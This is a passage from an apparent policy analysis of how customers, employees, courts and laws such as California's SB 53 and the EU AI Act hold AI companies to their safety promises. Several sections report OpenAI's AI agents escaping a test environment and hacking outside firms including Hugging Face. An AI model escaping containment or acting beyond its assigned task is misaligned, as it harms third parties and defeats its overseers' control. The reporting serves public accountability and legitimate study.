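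Anthropic's refusal is nonetheless a case of an AI company keeping a restriction at great cost. It refused before the downloads came, so it could not have counted on them. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This claim comes from a party to a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, the government made it much more expensive to keep a restriction than QuitGPT could have made it to relax one.

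### The government as a buyer

The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to have restrictions removed, whereas universities had used theirs to make Russell Athletic respect labour standards.

The government also went further than an ordinary buyer could. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a supply chain risk designation that Hegseth had imposed on Anthropic under one law, and found it was "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors not do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

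Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that the law's definition of this risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

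Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

OpenAI may face that choice. It says its limits on the Pentagon are enforceable because it runs its own safeguards and can update them. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic relied partly on the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". If OpenAI ever used its safeguards to block a military operation, the department could make a similar case against it. A supplier may therefore find it hard to enforce a contract's protections when the buyer is also the government.

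Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full appeals court. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving to other suppliers, and in September officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells to the Pentagon, so it had reason to play down any disruption. If Sankar was right, a company that refuses a government's terms can lose the business without stopping the use it objected to, as long as a rival accepts those terms.

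### A call to boycott the whole industry

On 9 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called for a public boycott of all generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that the leading companies were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan to manage the risks. He cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

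This is closer to a campaign about safety promises than QuitGPT was, and it would not simply move money from one developer to another. But customers would have to give up much more. People who left ChatGPT in March could switch to Claude within a minute, while those who follow Marcus have to do without any of these services. Egan and colleagues found that people value AI far more than they value any particular provider, which suggests that fewer would join.

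Their card records end in April and Zou's survey dates from June, so neither can show whether anyone took Marcus's advice. Four weeks after his call, PYMNTS published an estimate that 4.5 percent of Americans were paying for a chatbot, up from 2.9 percent in the April card data. Different methods may explain the gap, but the estimate gives no sign that subscribers left in large numbers.

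## Pressure from employees: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee who objects to an AI company's conduct may know much more about it than a customer, who usually knows only what journalists have found out. The employee may also be much harder to replace, whereas a customer who cancels a chatbot subscription costs the company a few hundred dollars a year.

### Why a company might listen to its staff

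Few people know how to build the most advanced AI models, and the companies compete fiercely to hire them. In January 2026 OpenAI hired three senior people, including two co-founders, from Thinking Machines, a smaller rival. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks. A researcher who resigns on principle can therefore soon be working for a competitor, in which case the company they left has lost an expert and strengthened a rival.

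Staff can also see things that boycotters can't, such as whether a safety team got the computers it was promised. In the model from the first section, they can raise both the chance that someone detects a broken promise and the loss that follows.

OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, when the company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. But the employees were demanding the resignation of directors whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, not defending a safety promise. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt.

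Employees who own shares have a reason to dislike expensive safety promises. If a pause delays a model and lowers the company's value, they lose money along with the investors.

Employees' bargaining power may not last either, because a walkout by researchers does less harm to a company whose models can do its research. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was predicting it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months.

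### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. More than 3,100 employees signed a protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the New York Times published it in April 2018. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy against ever building "warfare technology".

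By mid-May, according to Gizmodo, nearly 4,000 people had signed and about a dozen were resigning. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than 5 percent had signed and about one in 7,000 was resigning.

On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

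This is strong evidence that staff can change a company's policy. Google gave up the contract within three months of the protest becoming public, without a large consumer boycott or a new law. The contract's small size helped. According to internal emails reported by The Intercept, Maven might eventually bring in $250 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of $137 billion.

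In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It might have lost anyway, because it lacked some of the certifications it needed.

It is harder to tell how strictly Google kept its promise after that. In 2022 it won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract. Causing injury is not the "principal purpose" of a general computing service, whatever a military customer does with it, so Google could expand its defence business without clearly breaking the promise. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired about 50 people, according to the organisers.

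On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not build, which included weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google replaced the ban with a promise of human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which leaves much more room for argument about whether a particular project is allowed.

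The ban had lasted six years and eight months. Some employees complained on internal message boards, and the Alphabet Workers Union objected. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly because Google had dropped the ban. But employees did not protest on the scale of 2018, and Google did not restore the ban.

Part of the explanation may be that staff had more to fear, because Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and had shown that it would fire protesters. Staff who objected to weapons work also had fewer rivals to move to. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military uses in January 2024, and by the end of that year Meta and Anthropic had made their models available to American defence agencies.

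The 2018 protesters also had a specific contract to oppose, while those in 2025 had only a change of wording. By early 2026, employees again had a contract to argue about. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff at both companies called for limits on military AI and wrote that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract anyway, and a senior member of its robotics team resigned in protest, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

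### OpenAI's exit agreements and its computing pledge

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he believed he would lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

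Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it, though Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism against them.

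The other dispute concerned a promise from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. (Compute is computing power.)

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," Leike wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20 percent.

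OpenAI's pledge was smaller than the 20 percent of the company's compute that The Next Web describes. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and grew to 1,000. On a generous reading, the team should have had 20 units throughout, which would be only 2 percent of the larger total. On a less generous reading, it should have had the equivalent of 20 units for one year, spread over four years. That is 5 units at a time, or 0.5 percent of the larger total.

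The four years also do not end until July 2027. Until then, OpenAI could say it still has time to provide the rest, although this is hard to believe because it has dissolved the team.

OpenAI probably corrected the exit agreements and not the Superalignment team's shortfall in computing power mostly because correcting the agreements meant giving up much less. If OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, it lost almost nothing by giving up the right to do so. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use whatever it gave the team to train or run a product.

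Piper also had documents that any reader could understand, while Fortune had anonymous sources describing a budget that OpenAI did not publish. Every employee had a personal interest in the exit agreements because they could all expect to leave one day, whereas the computing pledge mattered most to one team, whose leaders had already left.

The shortfall did OpenAI little visible harm. Leike, a prominent researcher, moved to its rival Anthropic, but in October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. The Next Web reports that OpenAI later lost or disbanded two more teams working on the risks of advanced AI, one in October 2024 and one in February 2026.

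The quick correction also had limits. OpenAI had never promised not to use such exit agreements, so the episode shows that staff and journalists can end an embarrassing practice, which is easier than enforcing a promise that is expensive to keep. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research on the dangers of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect".

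### The letter and the resignations of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total soon passed 1,200.

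The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask any company to do so yet. They explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

An early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including its DeepMind unit. Based on LinkedIn staff totals, they made up about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. Across the three companies the figure was 4 percent, close to the share of Google's staff who had opposed Project Maven.

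But the two letters put very different pressure on employers. Google's staff had opposed a decision by their own managers. The 2026 letter was a joint request to the government, and managers signed it too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it, and nobody threatened to leave. The letter is good evidence of what people inside the industry believed, but it did not test whether staff could make a reluctant company keep its word.

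Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. In a post that had more than 115 million views by the next day, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while keeping his job.

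Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared that the race would force it to cut corners later, so he was not reporting a broken promise.

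David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that he had resigned because the company's culture was "broken". He thought OpenAI's method of fixing problems after it finds them "guarantees periodic failures", and he warned that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety measures.

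Robinson's complaint may matter more than a single broken rule, but it is harder to act on because campaigners can't easily check whether a company has become more careful. If they demand that a company delete a clause from a contract, they can see within days whether it has done so.

### What the leaders did next

The table separates what AI companies and their leaders had done by early December 2026 from what they had only proposed.

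| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some model training | July | Done |
| Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | September | Done |
| OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 | September | Done |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed a body to test models before release | September | Under discussion |
| Amodei called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" | September | Proposed for all AI companies |
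| Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers | November | Proposed |
| Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | November | Proposed |

Staff pressure does not clearly explain any of the completed steps. Altman said the Hugging Face hack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, he was also saying the world might have to pace AI development. The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came after both the resignation and a series of security incidents, so either could have prompted it.

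Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, announced his appointment to its board the day after Coxon resigned. The resignation is unlikely to have caused this, since a board seat usually takes longer than a day to arrange. His appointment could still make a difference, because he sits on the committee that oversees safety and security and has put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15 percent within three years. He wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

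The talks on a testing body had also begun before Coxon's resignation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that a July essay by Hassabis had prompted the talks. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to be able to make the company fix the problems testers find.

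In November, Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor.

Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree on a series of limits and to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Both plans depend on a legislature or on rival companies, so announcing them did not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to change anything.

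The resignations drew so much public attention that they probably made it easier for leaders to talk about slowing down. But Amodei had signed the July letter and OpenAI had endorsed it, so both companies had accepted much of the argument before Coxon left.

### Whether to stay or leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, publicly appealed to employees of the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He wanted researchers to join outside efforts such as LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Bengio founded LawZero, so he was also recruiting for his own organisation.

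The main objection to leaving is that it removes the people best placed to notice when a company breaks its word. Bengio himself accepts that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Someone who had led work on 12 launch reports would have a good chance of noticing if the thirteenth left out an important test. After that person leaves, their knowledge becomes more outdated with every new model.

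Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, but they may take part in causing enormous harm if they stay.

Staying helps the public only if employees can act on what they see. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Both accounts may be true, since the evidence that a company has neglected safety is often confidential. Whatever their cause, the dismissals gave colleagues who were thinking of speaking out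 a new reason to keep quiet. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but an employee has to be confident that a particular disclosure qualifies.

Benton chose a middle course, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the nonprofit that reviews AI companies' risk reports. A former insider knows which records to ask for and can publish criticism without risking a job at the company. But METR depends on people inside the company to keep accurate records and answer its questions honestly.

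A threat to leave can also achieve more than leaving. A researcher who resigns alone can do so only once, and the company may find a replacement within weeks. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023 without leaving, because hundreds of them had set the same condition for staying and had another employer waiting. Nobody has organised a threat on that scale over a safety promise. The 546 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter could have said which broken commitment would make them leave, and the company would then have had to weigh losing a tenth of its staff.

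## When a public statement becomes legally enforceable: Nike v. Kasky and AI safety laws

In 1996 and 1997, as news organisations reported abuses at factories making its shoes, Nike defended itself in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It said its suppliers obeyed local laws on pay, hours and safety, and that workers earned a "living wage", on average double the local minimum. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements about a report it had paid for, in which the former US ambassador Andrew Young found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions in China, Vietnam or Indonesia.

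Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998, claiming that these statements were false and misled customers. He relied on California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising, which at the time let anyone sue on the public's behalf. Kasky was challenging what Nike had told the public, not trying to enforce its code of conduct.

Some of the statements were specific enough to check, such as Nike's claim that workers were paid double the legal minimum wage. In Indonesia, the average exporting clothing or footwear plant paid only slightly more than the minimum in 1996. This doesn't prove Nike's claim wrong, because not all of those plants supplied Nike and the claim covered several countries. But a court could have tested the claim against Nike's own payroll records.

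### What the California Supreme Court decided

The US Constitution strongly protects speech on public issues, including speech by companies, but does not protect false advertising. Two lower courts dismissed Kasky's case because they saw Nike's statements as part of a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed their decisions by four votes to three.

The majority considered the speaker, the audience and the content of the statements. Nike sold shoes, and its audience included university athletic departments that bought them. Kasky alleged that Nike also aimed its press releases at shoppers, and he produced a letter in which its director of communications asked shoppers to remember that Nike was "the industry's leader in improving factory conditions". The disputed statements described Nike's own business. The court concluded that they were commercial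 speech, which a state may punish if it is false or misleading.

The majority did not expect this to silence honest companies. A company can check facts about its own operations more easily than anyone else can, and it has a commercial reason to keep talking. Nike also remained free to argue about globalisation, or about how far a brand should be responsible for its suppliers.

Justice Chin dissented, objecting that Nike's critics had full constitutional protection while Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual claim that proved inaccurate. He thought this handicapped one side of an important debate.

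The US Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling and heard arguments, but dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding it, which left the California decision in place. Nike settled that September, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a factory-monitoring body, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

### Truer statements or fewer statements

Nike reacted to the ruling by saying less. It did not publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002, and it limited its public appearances in California. In 2005 it published a new report, along with the names and addresses of more than 700 supplier factories. The judges were right that a company with something to sell would start talking again, but Nike took about three years to do so. Nike is only one company, and during the case it had a reason to show that the ruling was doing harm.

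AI companies face the same choice. If a false statement about safety can lead to a lawsuit, their lawyers will tell them to check their statements carefully, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones. Campaigners then have less to hold the companies to.

The ruling also applies more readily to factual claims than to promises. A statement such as "We test every model before release" is either true or false when a company makes it, but a promise such as "We will pause if the risks become too high" is hard to call deceptive unless the company never meant to keep it. Kasky's argument would have given campaigners little help against Anthropic when the company openly withdrew its pause pledge.

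It is also harder now for someone like Kasky to sue. In 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64, which lets private plaintiffs use these two laws only if they have lost money or property. Public prosecutors don't face that limit.

### What California requires of AI developers

California's SB 53 deals with both problems. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, so they can't avoid liability by saying nothing, and to follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

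The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework explaining how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

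When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which partly addresses Justice Chin's objection.

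Before 2026, a company could break its own safety framework without breaking any law. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that in August 2025 xAI published a safety policy and then released a coding model that violated it. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek a penalty for conduct like that.

The penalty is small, though. Each violation carries a maximum of $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Based on the revenue figures for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Another would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't include them.

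Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a campaigner who finds a violation has to persuade one elected official to act. Unions could start arbitration themselves under the Bangladesh Accord.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped that ban.

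The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the act another way.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
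| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Changing a framework | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five working days, with a log of what changed and why |

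Only the European fines are large enough to worry a leading developer by themselves. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year could owe up to $1.2 billion. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use that power.

### Did OpenAI break the Californian law?

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, made the first public allegation in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

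OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also acknowledged having no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

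If OpenAI thought its rule was unclear, it could have rewritten it before the release, and clarifying it only when the product came out looks self-serving. But a court may hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule that reasonable people read in two ways, so a company is safer under this law if its rules are vague than if they are precise.

The group's second allegation was stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The company said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing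 a tier for any of them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking. However, the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not cover loss of control. The omission was awkward because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

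OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But the law also requires a company to publish a summary of the results of its assessments under its framework, and anyone can check whether a safety report contains one. An allegation about the summary therefore depends much less on interpreting an ambiguous sentence.

In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The same month, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). By early December no court had ruled on either of the Midas Project's allegations.

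### The hack that the law did not cover

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack under SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the hack caused none of these.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. It makes an exception for behaviour that a test was "designed to elicit", and KQED reports that the exception applied to OpenAI's test. That seems debatable, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

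The public may learn little even when a company reports an incident. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. To protect trade secrets or security, companies can also redact the documents they publish, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

### Can a company still rewrite its framework?

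SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework at any time without anyone's permission. The company must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but the justification does not have to be a good one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

In the model from the first section, the law gives companies a stronger reason not to break a promise quietly, but almost no extra reason not to rewrite it. So it should lead companies that don't want to keep a promise to change it publicly. That is an improvement, because outsiders at least find out. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after the law took effect, and published its reasons.

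The 30-day deadline leaves another gap. A company could change a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change four weeks later. The law doesn't specify which version the company must follow in the meantime.

Companies can also split their promises between a legal compliance document and a voluntary one. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI similarly has a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. A cautious lawyer would put only promises that are easy to keep in the compliance document. This may not work, because SB 53 defines a framework as written procedures for managing catastrophic risk, whatever their title. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary document counts too.

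The EU gives companies less freedom. Its code requires signatories to deal with four dangers, which OpenAI later listed in its Frontier Governance Framework, and not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. A company can't rewrite the code as it can its own framework, but it still decides, at least at first, what level of risk is acceptable. The code's effect therefore depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge that judgment.

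### Suing over what a company said

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law that Kasky had used and a law against public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the community. That page does not cite SB 53, though the unfair competition law lets a court punish violations of other laws.

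Part of the case closely resembles Kasky's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned from Hugging Face about the two-and-a-half-day attack. If OpenAI made those assurances, they were statements of fact about its own operations, which the judges in 2002 thought a company could easily check.

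Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, even an official with legal powers has struggled to get the information that campaigners lack.

Breaking the unfair competition law can also cost a company much more than breaking SB 53. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic implants.

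Other states have used their own consumer laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they put speed and profit ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Eight more states sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press. These suits mostly concern harm to users, especially children, so they put little pressure on companies to keep promises about catastrophic risks.

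Investors may have a stronger claim than customers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement was false or misleading about something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This gives a company a strong reason to be candid. Anthropic disclosed in a registration statement that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

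Courts have often dismissed investors' lawsuits over general statements of good intentions. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics was too "aspirational" to mislead anyone. Specific claims about safety are riskier for companies. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, investors sued Massey Energy over its statements about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

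But securities law protects people who buy shares, and a company can satisfy it by describing a danger without reducing it. If a filing warns that the company may weaken its safety promises, investors will find it hard to claim they were misled when it does.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025, former employees, legal scholars and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. Charities and community groups also campaigned against it. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

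The campaigners had found officials with real power over OpenAI. Attorneys general supervise charities, and the company could not safely restructure if either of the two reviewing its plans objected. They also used the review to raise other concerns, such as how ChatGPT treated children, which was the subject of a joint letter in September 2025 (Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

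OpenAI signed an agreement with California in October 2025. Attorney General Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Under the agreement, the nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the directors of the business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests. OpenAI can change its safety frameworks on its own, but it can't do the same with these terms.

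A year later, the OpenAI Report Card, written by critics of the company, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the board of the business. It also noted that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in about two years, and questioned whether the safety committee had enough staff and resources. The critics had already opposed the board structure, and some of their complaints are about things the agreement doesn't forbid.

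The report card also helps explain why Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint one more director who was not on the board of the business, and it appointed him about six weeks before the deadline.

This agreement is the clearest AI case of campaigners turning public pressure into an obligation. It produced changes that outsiders can check, such as a new director. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives safety more weight in private decisions, and the Hugging Face hack is a discouraging sign.

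### Protection for staff who report a breach

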